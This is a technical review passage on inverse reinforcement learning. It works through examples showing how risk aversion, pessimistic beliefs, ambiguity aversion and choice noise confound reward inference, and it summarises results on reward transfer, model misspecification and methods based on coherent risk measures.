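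The driver agrees if the accidents are independent. The chance of exactly one accident is 0.095 and the chance of two is 0.0025, which gives a utility of −(0.095 × 100 + 0.0025 × 400) = −10.5. But if the only danger is ice, which causes an accident on both trips or on neither, the total cost is 20 with probability 0.05, the utility is −20, and the driver pays the toll. Under the learned reward, the expected return of the trips is still −10, because it depends only on how likely each event is at each step, not on whether bad events occur together.

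### When the risk attitude is not linear in probabilities

Under expected utility, doubling the chance of an accident doubles its weight in the decision. This isn't true of CVaR, so a risk-neutral fit to a CVaR expert can fail even in a single-step problem.

Suppose an accident has a cost of 10, arriving safely has a cost of zero, and the expert minimises CVaR at α = 0.2. If the accident probability is 0.05, accidents make up a quarter of the worst fifth of cases, so the expert treats the risk as equivalent to a guaranteed cost of 0.05 × 10/0.2 = 2.5. An observer can measure this value by finding the largest guaranteed cost the expert would accept to avoid the risk. If the observer assumes the expert is risk-neutral, they will infer that an accident has a cost of 50, because 0.05 × 50 = 2.5.

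At an accident probability of 0.5, the worst fifth of cases consists entirely of accidents, so the expert assesses the risk at a cost of 10. Under the learned reward, the expected cost is 0.5 × 50 = 25. If the alternative is a sure cost of 12, the expert takes the risk, but an agent with the learned reward accepts the sure cost. The agent's choice is worse by the expert's assessment and also on average, since the risk has an average cost of only 5.

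The error can go the other way. An observer who had learned the reward at a probability of 0.5 would have inferred an accident cost of 20. At a probability of 0.05, an agent with that reward would pay at most 1 to avoid the risk.

| Accident probability | Expert's assessment | Prediction if learned at 0.05 | Prediction if learned at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
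| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 20 |

Risk aversion in the expert can therefore make the learned reward either too cautious or not cautious enough under new dynamics. The reward exaggerates the danger when accidents go from rare to common, and understates it when they go from common to rare.

The table also shows that the reward learned at 0.05 is exactly right for every probability up to 0.2, because CVaR is five times the average cost throughout that range. An observer could test the reward on a hundred roads with accident probabilities between 1 and 20 per cent, find no errors, and still be badly wrong about a more dangerous road.

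Even if the value of each sure cost can vary, no risk-neutral reward fits both of the expert's indifferences. The expert is indifferent between a sure cost of 10 and an accident with probability 0.2, so a risk-neutral fit must make the sure cost one-fifth as bad as an accident. But the expert is also indifferent between that same cost and a certain accident, so the fit must make them equally bad.

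### Ambiguity can block transfer even when the model is right

In the accident example, the observer's data identify a single accident cost, but it is wrong. Transfer can also fail when the observer has the right model of the expert but several rewards fit the data. Skalse and Abate treat these as separate challenges for inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose the driver really is risk-neutral, and the observer has learned that the short road has an average cost of 3. The observer knows that travel time accounts for 2 of this, but suspects that the driver also dislikes the road itself, perhaps because it is ugly. If the dislike costs k and a crash costs c, any combination with k + 0.1c = 1 fits the learned average. If the crash probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the short road's average cost could be anywhere from 3, if the driver minds only the ugliness, to 7, if only the crash. The long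 road costs 4, so the observer can't tell which road the driver would take.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a general version of this ambiguity, called redistribution, for rewards that can depend on the next state. Redistribution raises the reward for one possible next state and lowers the reward for another so that the action's average reward stays the same. For example, adding 9 to the reward for crashing and subtracting 1 from the reward for arriving safely leaves the average unchanged when the crash probability is 0.1. At 0.5, the same change raises the average by 4. Multiplying both adjustments by a constant can shift the average at 0.5 by any amount, up or down, without affecting it at 0.1. So if an action has different effects in a new environment, a risk-neutral expert's behaviour in the old one does not determine that action's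 average reward in the new one.

An observer can hedge against this ambiguity by choosing the policy whose worst-case loss over the feasible set of rewards is smallest, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In the example, taking the short road could lose as much as 3 and taking the long road at most 1, so the observer would choose the long road. But this guarantee assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set. In the accident example, the feasible set at a probability of 0.05 contains only a cost of 50, which is not the true cost, so hedging gives no protection.

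### How different the training environments need to be

A second environment can remove this ambiguity, but the observer can only estimate the expert's policies, and Cao and colleagues warned that small errors in these estimates can matter a great deal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that transfer can fail badly even when the two environments pass the rank test.

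Their counterexample has two states, two actions, and an entropy-regularised expert who gets a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first training environment, the actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in one state has an effect of size β. The pair of environments passes the rank test for any β above zero. Yet when β is small, the exact opposite of the true reward also explains both policies almost perfectly, because the expert has little influence over the next state and so little reason to prefer either action. In a third environment where the actions have a larger effect, an agent with the reversed reward loses about 4.81 in discounted value.

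Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment has a space of reward changes that its expert's behaviour cannot reveal. Constant changes belong to every such space and are harmless, so the relevant quantity is the smallest angle θ between the two spaces once constants are set aside. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, then in any new environment the learned reward loses at most

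C ε / sin²(θ/2),

where C depends on the problem. At an angle of 10 degrees, the bound is about 66 times as large as at 90 degrees. The constant can also be very large: for the usual entropy bonus, their estimate of it grows exponentially with how far ahead the expert looks. These are worst-case guarantees, and transfer may succeed without them.

With only one expert, they guarantee transfer only to similar dynamics, and the possible loss grows with the largest angle between the old environment's space and the new one's.

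An experiment tested the theory on a 6-by-6 grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The wind strength varied, and the learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then worked better under a south wind and in a grid with rearranged controls. The experiment also showed that learning a transferable reward this way takes a great many demonstrations.

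Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the number of demonstrations by letting the learner choose where to watch the expert. The learner tries every available environment, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. They prove that the loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. The loss in any other environment has a second term, which comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, so reducing it requires a better set of environments rather than more demonstrations.

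One experiment used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 quite varied training environments. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the measure was its largest loss over 1,000 new environments. Learning a reward from a single environment led to a loss of 0.244, worse than the 0.200 from copying the expert's policy from one environment. Cycling through all ten environments reduced the loss of the learned reward to 0.196, and choosing environments actively from the start reduced it to 0.126. The simulated experts followed the assumed model exactly, so a wrong model of the expert cannot explain these failures.

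### What the theorems guarantee when the model is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2023) work out exactly when a wrong model of the expert is harmless. They consider a learner with unlimited data who assumes that an expert with reward R behaves according to a model f, when the expert really behaves according to g. The learner finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under f. If this reward is always equivalent to the true one, f is robust to the mistake. They also require that f could have produced the behaviour, since otherwise the result depends on how a particular algorithm responds to data that is impossible under f.

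Assuming that f works when it is correct, they prove that it is robust to g if and only if

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is some transformation that turns each reward into an equivalent one. In other words, the real expert must behave just as the assumed kind of expert would with an equivalent reward. One of their definitions counts two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order by expected return. They prove that this happens exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution.

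In the accident example, suppose the CVaR expert chooses only between roads that differ in their accident probability, and no probability is above 0.2. Risk aversion then multiplies every road's cost by five. This is positive scaling, so assuming risk neutrality does no harm. If the expert can also pay a toll, risk aversion multiplies the cost of accidents but not the toll. None of the three permitted changes can do this, so the risk-neutral model is not robust.

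This definition uses expected return under the true reward as the standard, so even the harmless case at the start of the section counts as a failure. The driver with utility −G² pays a toll of 4 to avoid an accident whenever its probability is above 0.16, and the fitted values of −16 and −100 predict this correctly. But someone who wanted to minimise the average cost would pay only above 0.4. The fitted reward is right for someone choosing on the driver's behalf, but wrong for an insurer who covers thousands of drivers and cares about the average, or for a researcher who wants to know how bad the driver thinks accidents are.

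Other guarantees allow the expert to be slightly suboptimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with K experts, each within δ of the assumed optimum, their bounds still hold if ε increases by 2Kδ. More data does not reduce this extra error. In the bound for two experts, the extra error is also divided by sin²(θ/2), so a small mistake about the expert can lead to a large error if the training environments are similar.

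Villin and colleagues assume that one reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in all the training environments. Under this assumption, a policy trained on the learned reward performs about as well as the expert. Beyond the usual estimation error, the policy has an extra loss proportional to the expert's largest loss in any training environment, measured by the expert's true reward. More demonstrations don't remove this extra loss. The result covers experts who are slightly mistaken about the task and experts whose choices are slightly more or less random than the learner assumes. The learner's error about randomness only rescales the whole reward.

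Risk aversion fits this assumption poorly. Explaining a CVaR expert's behavior may require an accident cost of 50 in one environment and 20 in another, so there may be no single reward that explains both. Even if there is one, it may not be close enough to the true reward. It must be within 1/R, where R grows with the square of the task's length. With the settings in their experiments, R = 20 × 100 × 101 = 202,000, so the two rewards could differ by only about 0.000005 on a scale where the whole reward can have size 1. Inferring an accident cost of 50 when the true cost is 10 is a far larger error than that.

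The guarantee also concerns expected return under the true reward. A risk-averse expert may prefer a policy with a lower expected return, so a reward that satisfied the bound could still lead to choices the expert would reject.

### Experiments with wrong models of people

It is hard to test these failures on real people, because nobody knows a person's true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with known rewards and known biases. They changed one part at a time of the calculation that a rational agent uses to plan ahead:

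- Noise: the person chooses better actions more often, but not always.
- Illusion of control: the person treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are, or sometimes less.
- Optimism or pessimism: the person overestimates the probability of good or bad outcomes.
- Prospect bias: the person feels losses and gains unequally, and is less sensitive to large amounts.
- Extremal bias: the person cares about the best moment instead of the total.
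- Short-sightedness: the person discounts too steeply, plans only a few steps ahead, or discounts hyperbolically.

Chan and colleagues ran their main tests in 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate. They scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Spreading the probability evenly over the candidates would score log 64 ≈ 4.16.

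An observer who wrongly assumed that the person was rational apart from some noise did much worse than an observer with the right model. The loss could even be higher than if the observer had never watched the person. This can happen because the observer treats each biased choice as evidence and becomes confident in the wrong reward. In a grid example, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. The observer concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one.

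When the observer had the right model, every bias except prospect bias had some setting that made the person's behaviour more informative than a rational person's. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, and the observer's loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the loss was 0.690. Assuming the wrong model did great harm in the driving simulation too.

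None of these biases is a risk attitude in the sense of a ranking of distributions of return. Despite its name, prospect bias applies only to the reward at each step, and Chan and colleagues then add up and average the results as usual. They note that this is equivalent to having a different reward. A risk-neutral observer free to fit any reward could therefore describe a person with prospect bias perfectly and predict their choices correctly under any dynamics, but the observer in the experiment could choose only from the 64 candidates.

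Pessimism is the closest to risk aversion. The simulated pessimist multiplies the probability of each next state by exp(ω × value), where ω is negative, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With ω = −0.2 and an accident cost of 10, the pessimist treats an accident probability of 0.05 as 0.28, and a probability of 0.5 as 0.88. A risk-neutral observer who watched the pessimist when the probability was 0.05 would infer an accident cost of 56. If the probability then rose to 0.5, the observer would predict that the pessimist assesses the expected cost at 28, when the pessimist actually assesses it at 8.8. The error is similar to the one for the CVaR expert. So the experiments suggest that overlooking risk aversion could do serious harm, but they do not measure how much.

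Chan and colleagues also found that, in many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. The same is true in the accident example. Suppose the observer knows that the expert uses CVaR but thinks that α is 0.25 instead of 0.2. From the assessment of 2.5 at a probability of 0.05, the observer infers an accident cost of 12.5 and predicts an assessment of 12.5 at a probability of 0.5. The error is 2.5, compared with 15 for the observer who assumed risk neutrality, but it is still large enough to predict the wrong choice when the alternative is a sure cost of 12.

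### Using two environments to test the model

An observer can use the same failures to detect a wrong model. The observer finds the feasible set of risk-neutral rewards in each of two environments and checks whether the sets overlap. If they don't, no risk-neutral reward explains the expert's behaviour in both.

In the accident example, two ordinary choices are enough to rule out a risk-neutral expert. When the accident probability is 0.05, the expert pays a toll of 2 to avoid the risk, which would be risk-neutral only if an accident cost at least 40. When the probability is 0.5, the expert takes the risk rather than pay 12, which would be risk-neutral only if an accident cost at most 24. The contradiction holds however bad a toll of 2 is, provided that the 12 consists of six such tolls and costs add up. Under risk neutrality, the first choice implies that six tolls are at most 0.3 times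 as bad as an accident, while the second implies that they are at least 0.5 times as bad.

This test needs more than one environment when the expert is entropy-regularised. Cao and colleagues proved that some risk-neutral reward explains any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so the risk-neutral model always fits a single environment. Two environments give more equations than the observer has values to adjust. The extra equations hold if the model is right and generally fail if it is wrong. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 equations and at most 39 effective unknowns, which leaves at least 61 conditions to check. The observer does not need to know how noisy the expert is, as long as the noise is the same in both environments.

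Estimated policies never satisfy such equations exactly, so the observer has to work out how large a mismatch would arise by chance alone. With more data, a mismatch caused by chance shrinks towards zero, but one caused by a wrong model does not.

Passing the test is weak evidence of risk neutrality. The CVaR expert passes in any two environments where the accident probability is at most 0.2, because an accident cost of 50 explains its behavior in both. An expected-utility expert who receives all the reward at the end passes in every pair of environments if the observer fits a separate reward to each outcome. The test is more likely to detect a risk attitude if the probability of bad outcomes differs greatly between the environments, or if outcomes are certain in one and risky in the other.

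Failing the test shows that something in the model is wrong, but it need not be the assumption about risk. The expert may plan only a few steps ahead, act more randomly in one environment than in the other, or care about something that the observer's description of the states leaves out. The observer may also be wrong about the dynamics. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner whose environment differs from the expert's without the learner knowing how. They prove that, compared with learning from an expert in the learner's own environment, the mismatch changes performance by at most

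γ R d / (1 − γ)²,

where R is now the largest reward in absolute value and d measures how much the transition probabilities differ. They also show that this bound is tight. For a crash probability of 0.10 instead of 0.05, d is 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, the bound is 9, although no return can be larger than 10.

More environments can help narrow down the cause. The inferred accident cost is the same at every probability for a risk-neutral expert, but for the CVaR expert it stays at 50 up to a probability of 0.2, then falls to 20 at 0.5 and 10 at 1. Even a complete curve may have more than one explanation, though. A risk-neutral driver who thinks accidents are five times as likely as they are, and certain once the true probability reaches 0.2, would produce the same curve.

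## What else can be mistaken for risk aversion?

A risk-neutral driver who overestimates the chance of an accident can make the same choices as a risk-averse driver who knows the true chance. An observer who misjudges how random the driver's choices are will also misjudge how risk-averse the driver is. Beliefs and noise are therefore unknowns, along with the reward and the risk attitude.

### Pessimistic beliefs

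Coherent risk measures resemble pessimism because, by the representation theorem, each one equals the highest average cost over a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope. Singh and colleagues write each distribution in the envelope as a distortion of the true one, in which an outcome with true probability p(i) gets probability p(i)ζ(i). The weights ζ(i) are non-negative, and the distorted probabilities sum to one.

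For CVaR, the envelope contains every distortion whose weights are at most 1/α. The expert in the previous section faced a 5 per cent chance of an accident costing 10. At α = 0.2 the limit is 5, so the worst permitted distortion raises that probability to 25 per cent, and the expert assessed the risk at 2.5. A risk-neutral driver who believes the probability is 25 per cent also arrives at 2.5. Both would pay the same tolls to avoid the road, and more observations of the same choice would not distinguish them.

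The difference matters to anyone who chooses a road for the driver. If the driver has the accident figures wrong, someone with the right figures should usually take the risky road when it is better on average. If the driver is risk-averse, the person choosing should respect the driver's caution.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated an agent that is cautious only because of its beliefs. It moves around a grid where steps sometimes go sideways, and it underestimates how reliable its steps are. It therefore takes a long detour around dangerous squares that it would probably never have touched. An overconfident agent overestimates how reliable its steps are and appears to enjoy risk.

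### Reversing the payoff

An observer can tell the two drivers apart by turning the bad event into a good one. Suppose the same 5 per cent event now brings a gain of 10. The driver who believes the event has a 25 per cent chance of happening values this prospect at 2.5. The CVaR expert values it at 0, because the worst fifth of cases contains no gains.

| Expert | Cost of a 5% chance of losing 10 | Value of a 5% chance of gaining 10 |
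|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, correct belief | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk-neutral, believes 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Exponential utility, β ≈ −0.33 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| Pessimist whose beliefs follow the payoff | 2.5 | 0.08 |

The representation theorem explains the result. A risk-neutral expert with a fixed belief has an envelope containing a single distribution, so reversing the payoff only changes the sign of the assessment. A risk-averse expert has a larger envelope and evaluates each payoff under the distribution that is worst for it. Here the envelope contains every probability from 0 to 25 per cent, and the expert uses 25 per cent for the loss and 0 per cent for the gain. In general, ρ(Z) + ρ(−Z) is the difference between the highest and lowest expected values of Z across the envelope. It is 2.5 for the CVaR expert and zero for a risk-neutral expert with any fixed belief,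 whether or not that belief is correct.

The test cannot settle the last row of the table, which describes the simulated pessimist of Chan and colleagues (ω = −0.185), who inflates the probability of whatever would be bad. This pessimist's beliefs change with the payoff, much like the CVaR expert's worst case. The test also cannot separate a fixed false belief from probability weighting, in which people know the true probabilities but overweight small ones for gains and losses alike.

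In practice, the expert must no longer face the original danger. If the driver has to take the risky road anyway, a ticket that pays 10 after an accident is insurance, and the CVaR expert would pay 2.5 for it, just as the pessimist would. The observer must also know how much the expert values the gain, because a risk-neutral driver with correct beliefs would pay 2.5 as well if the prize were worth 50 to them. A refusal to pay anything is easier to interpret. At α = 0.2, a CVaR expert will pay nothing for a ticket, however large the prize, unless the chance of winning is above 80 per cent, which rules out anyone who buys ordinary lottery tickets for the money.

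### Unknown probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg proposed a thought experiment with two urns. Urn 1 contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and Urn 2 contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Singh and colleagues report that people overwhelmingly prefer to draw from Urn 1 when a red ball pays $10, and that they still prefer Urn 1 when black pays instead. An observer can compare these choices without knowing how much people value the prize.

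No single belief fits both choices, because the first implies that fewer than half the balls in Urn 2 are red and the second implies that fewer than half are black. How much the person values $10 makes no difference. The only outcomes are $10 and nothing, so anyone who wants the money should pick the urn with the better chance. The usual explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, which is separate from a dislike of risk when the probabilities are known.

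An envelope can represent both risk aversion and ambiguity aversion. Suppose someone uses CVaR at α = 0.8 and thinks that Urn 2 could have anywhere from 40 to 60 winning balls. Either urn would be worth $5 on average if the colours were evenly split. This person values Urn 1 at $3.75 because of risk aversion, and Urn 2 at only $2.50 because they also assume the worst about its contents. An observer who saw only the value for Urn 2, and assumed the person thought it was evenly split, would infer α ≈ 0.67 and wrongly predict a value of $2.50 for Urn 1.

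Singh and colleagues assume that their expert knows which disturbances can happen but not how likely each one is, which is realistic for driving. The envelope they infer therefore mixes risk aversion with ambiguity aversion, and they consider it an advantage that one model covers both. This causes no problem if the driver stays equally uninformed. But if the driver reads the accident statistics, the part due to ambiguity aversion should shrink while the part due to risk aversion remains, and the envelope alone doesn't show how large each part is.

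### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Rawat and Rust survey inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics, dynamic discrete choice. They count the unknowns and conclude that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor. With 20 states and 5 actions, for example, a policy has 80 independent numbers, while beliefs about the dynamics alone have 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900.

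When an expert's beliefs are unknown, economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate the dynamics from data and treat them as the expert's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and add that even methods that never estimate the dynamics implicitly depend on it, because they use the transitions that happened instead of those the expert expected.

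Even a tiny error about the transition probabilities the expert plans with can matter in principle. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards at distance 0 rank all policies alike, and rewards at 0.5 have almost nothing in common. They prove that if the expert's transition probabilities or discount factor differ even slightly from those the observer assumes, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This is because changes to a reward can cancel out on average under one set of probabilities but not under another. For example, adding 900 to the reward for crashing and subtracting 100 from the reward for arriving safely leaves the short road's average unchanged at a crash probability of 0.1, but raises it by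 1 at 0.101. This is a worst-case result, and few people have rewards like that. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards in advance might avoid the problem, provided that the true reward is still among the candidates.

The alternative is to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Rust and three co-authors, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then estimate how servers thought the direction of their serve affected their chances. They attributed the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. Tennis suits this purpose because a game has only two outcomes. As with the two roads that differed only in crash probability, a player who wants to win should maximise the chance of winning whatever their attitude to risk, so neither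 the reward nor the risk attitude can explain the mistakes. For the same reason, the study provides no information about the players' risk attitudes.

In route choice, a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints when the observer's description of the states is incomplete, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of the field. A traveller who has never heard of a bridge will look like someone who dislikes it. Rawat and Rust also see little work on whether people fail to make the best choice because they cannot optimise or because their beliefs are wrong.

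It may be possible to predict some of an agent's actions without settling whether it is risk-averse. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's whole model of the world as unknown and works out which actions the agent might take in a new situation under any model that remains possible. This set of actions could be small even when the models differ a lot.

### Randomness in choice

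In the entropy-regularised model, the noise level λ sets how random the expert's choices are. The policy depends only on the ratio of reward to noise, so an observer who assumes a noise level of λ′ when the true one is λ infers every reward multiplied by λ′/λ. Skalse and Abate note that for a risk-neutral expert, the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly. However, an agent that imitates the expert using the rescaled reward with the true noise level will be too consistent or too erratic. Villin and colleagues show that the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the relative error.

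If the expert has exponential utility and chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(V/λ), where V is the option's entropic value, then multiplying the rewards and λ by k and dividing β by k leaves every choice probability the same. This extends the exchange in Section 2 between the unit of reward and the risk coefficient β to include the noise level λ. The driver with β = −0.2 values the short road at about −4.47 and the long road at −4, so with λ = 1 they take the long road about 62 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes λ = 2 can fit this equally well by doubling all the rewards and setting β = −0.1, and so concludes that the driver is half as risk-averse. Behaviour can reveal at most the product βλ, which is the driver's risk coefficient when rewards are measured in units of λ.

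The error can go the other way if the observer already knows the rewards. The observer then can't rescale them to make up for a wrong λ, so the whole error ends up in β. To explain 62 per cent with λ = 2, the long road must be better by 0.94 instead of 0.47, which takes β ≈ −0.24. With λ = 0.5, the observer would infer β ≈ −0.18. Assuming too much noise moves the estimate away from −0.15, the value at which the driver is indifferent, and assuming too little moves it closer. An observer who knows the rewards can avoid this by first measuring λ from how often the driver picks the worse of two roads with known, certain costs.

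CVaR keeps its advantage here because a wrong noise level changes the scale of the inferred costs but not α, as long as that scale is a free parameter.

Noise alone can also produce caution. In the entropy-regularised model, the value of a state is λ log Σ exp(Q/λ), summed over the available actions, so a state with two good actions has a higher value than a state with one. Suppose λ = 1 and the shorter of two paths runs along a cliff, where one action continues with a reward of 0 and the other falls off with a reward of −100. The longer path gives 0.5 less reward, but both actions there are safe. The cliff path has a value of about 0 and the longer one −0.5 + log 2 ≈ 0.19, so the expert takes the longer path about 55 per cent of the time.

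This looks like fear of falling, although the expert is risk-neutral and nothing in the environment is random. An observer who treated the noise as error in carrying out an ordinary plan would expect the longer path only 38 per cent of the time, and might attribute the additional choices of that path to risk aversion. Replacing the cliff with a wall would distinguish the two explanations. The expert would still have one good action on the shorter path, so it would choose the longer one just as often, whereas someone afraid of falling would switch to the shorter path.

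### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

Each of these confusions has its own remedy, but each remedy assumes that the observer knows the other possible explanations for the expert's behavior. In the most general version of the problem, the observer assumes nothing about how the expert chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes beliefs, noise and risk attitude. The observer knows the policy perfectly and wants to split it into p and R.

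Any reward at all is compatible with any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce that policy. More environments do not help, since such a planner can produce the right behaviour in each of them. The natural reply is that this planner is a contrived explanation, and that the observer should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows:

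1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair is a planner that ignores a reward of zero. Another is a planner that looks only at the next reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

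Negating the true reward R also gives an explanation of the same behaviour that is about as simple. A planner that minimises −R acts exactly like one that maximises R, and negating both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the program. Favouring the simpler explanation therefore doesn't help us decide whether a driver wants to be safe and plans well, or wants to crash and plans terribly.

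The argument requires a programming language in which these operations are short, which is a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must record the size of every human bias. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The main result doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the true pair were as simple as the others, simplicity would give no reason to choose it.

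They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that no observation can supply these assumptions. Methods for inferring risk attitude make such assumptions all the time. For example, requiring the utility function to be increasing rules out the driver who seeks crashes.

People also disagree about what is rational under risk. In the Allais paradox, many people choose between gambles in a way that no utility function can explain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer can't tell from the choices alone whether to correct the Allais pattern as a mistake or respect it as a preference.

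### Learning the planner from many tasks

Shah and colleagues accept the impossibility result and ask how much an observer can learn by adding weak assumptions. They assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. With known rewards, they train the network on 7,000 tasks to imitate the person, then freeze it and search for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in another 1,000. Without known rewards, they first train it to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjust the network and the rewards together on 8,000 tasks.

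They tested both versions on 14-by-14 grids with 12 simulated people: an optimal planner, five biased ones, and a noisy copy of each of these six. They scored each version by the fraction of the maximum possible reward an agent earned when it planned with the inferred rewards.

| Model of the person | Average over all 12 | Underconfident person |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 67.0% | 88.0% |
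| Network trained on a noisily rational agent | 79.7% | 74.7% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.7% |
| Network and rewards learned together, from an optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Network and rewards learned together, from no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Near-exact planner that assumes optimality | 71.9% | 98.9% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues stress that the network is a poor planner, and that this hurts performance more than the flexibility helps. For the optimal person, the near-exact planner scored 98.1 per cent, while the network trained with known rewards scored only 86.9. The near-exact planner did worse on average because it failed with some of the noisy people, scoring as little as 8.7 per cent.

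The underconfident person is the one whose false beliefs look like caution, and for this person the near-exact planner recovered almost all the reward despite its wrong model. Shah and colleagues suggest why assuming optimality can work so well. A person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however odd the route. Their score depends on finding that square, so it would not detect an observer who mistook the detour for a strong dislike of the squares along the direct route. That error would matter if the layout changed. None of the 12 people was risk-averse in the sense of ranking distributions of return, so the experiment did not test whether the method can learn a risk attitude.

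The version without an optimal start shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Shah and colleagues also moved the walls and had each method predict what the person would do next. For the underconfident person, the version without an optimal start was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the version with one. It predicted the person's behaviour better than any other method, even though the rewards it had inferred were almost worthless.

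## How do methods based on coherent risk measures infer cost and risk attitude together?

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) assumes much more about the planner than Shah and colleagues, who allowed it to be almost anything a neural network can represent. It assumes that the expert minimises a coherent risk measure, which is the highest average cost over a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope. The unknowns are then the cost function and the risk envelope. Singh and colleagues, largely the same team, later added a convergence proof, a model of planning over several uncertain events and a more realistic driving experiment.

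### Finding the envelope when the observer knows the cost

The simplest version has an expert who makes one choice, after which one of L possible disturbances occurs. The observer knows what each action u would cost under each disturbance j, written g_j(u). The expert chooses the action that minimises

max Σ q(j) g_j(u), over all q in the envelope.

For example, suppose a driver follows another car at a gap of u car lengths, between 0 and 4. The cost is (4 − u)² if the leader brakes and u² if it doesn't. With only two disturbances, a single number q, the probability of braking, specifies the distribution. A risk-neutral driver who believed this probability was q would leave a gap of 4q. If the driver's envelope runs from q = 0.1 to q = 0.25, the worst case at any gap below 2 is q = 0.25, because braking is then the more expensive event, so the driver leaves a gap of 4 × 0.25 = 1.

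An observer who sees this gap can work backwards:

1. Find every distribution under which the action would be optimal for a risk-neutral expert. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard conditions for an optimum under constraints, require the average cost to have zero slope at the chosen action, unless the action is at the edge of its permitted range. Here the slope is 2u − 8q, so a gap of 1 gives q = 0.25.
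2. Among these distributions, take the highest average cost of the observed action and call it τ′. Here it is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.
3. Conclude that no distribution in the envelope gives the observed action an average cost above τ′. Here 9q + (1 − q) ≤ 3, so q ≤ 0.25.

The last inequality describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The whole envelope must lie inside it because the envelope always contains some distribution that attains the expert's worst-case cost τ* and also makes the action optimal for a risk-neutral expert. Step 1 includes that distribution among its candidates, so τ′ is at least τ*. No distribution in the envelope gives the chosen action a cost above τ*, so none gives it a cost above τ′.

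The observer starts with the set of all possible distributions and cuts away part of it after each observed action. Each cut requires solving one linear program, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints, and computers do this quickly. As long as the expert acts optimally, the remaining set always contains the true envelope.

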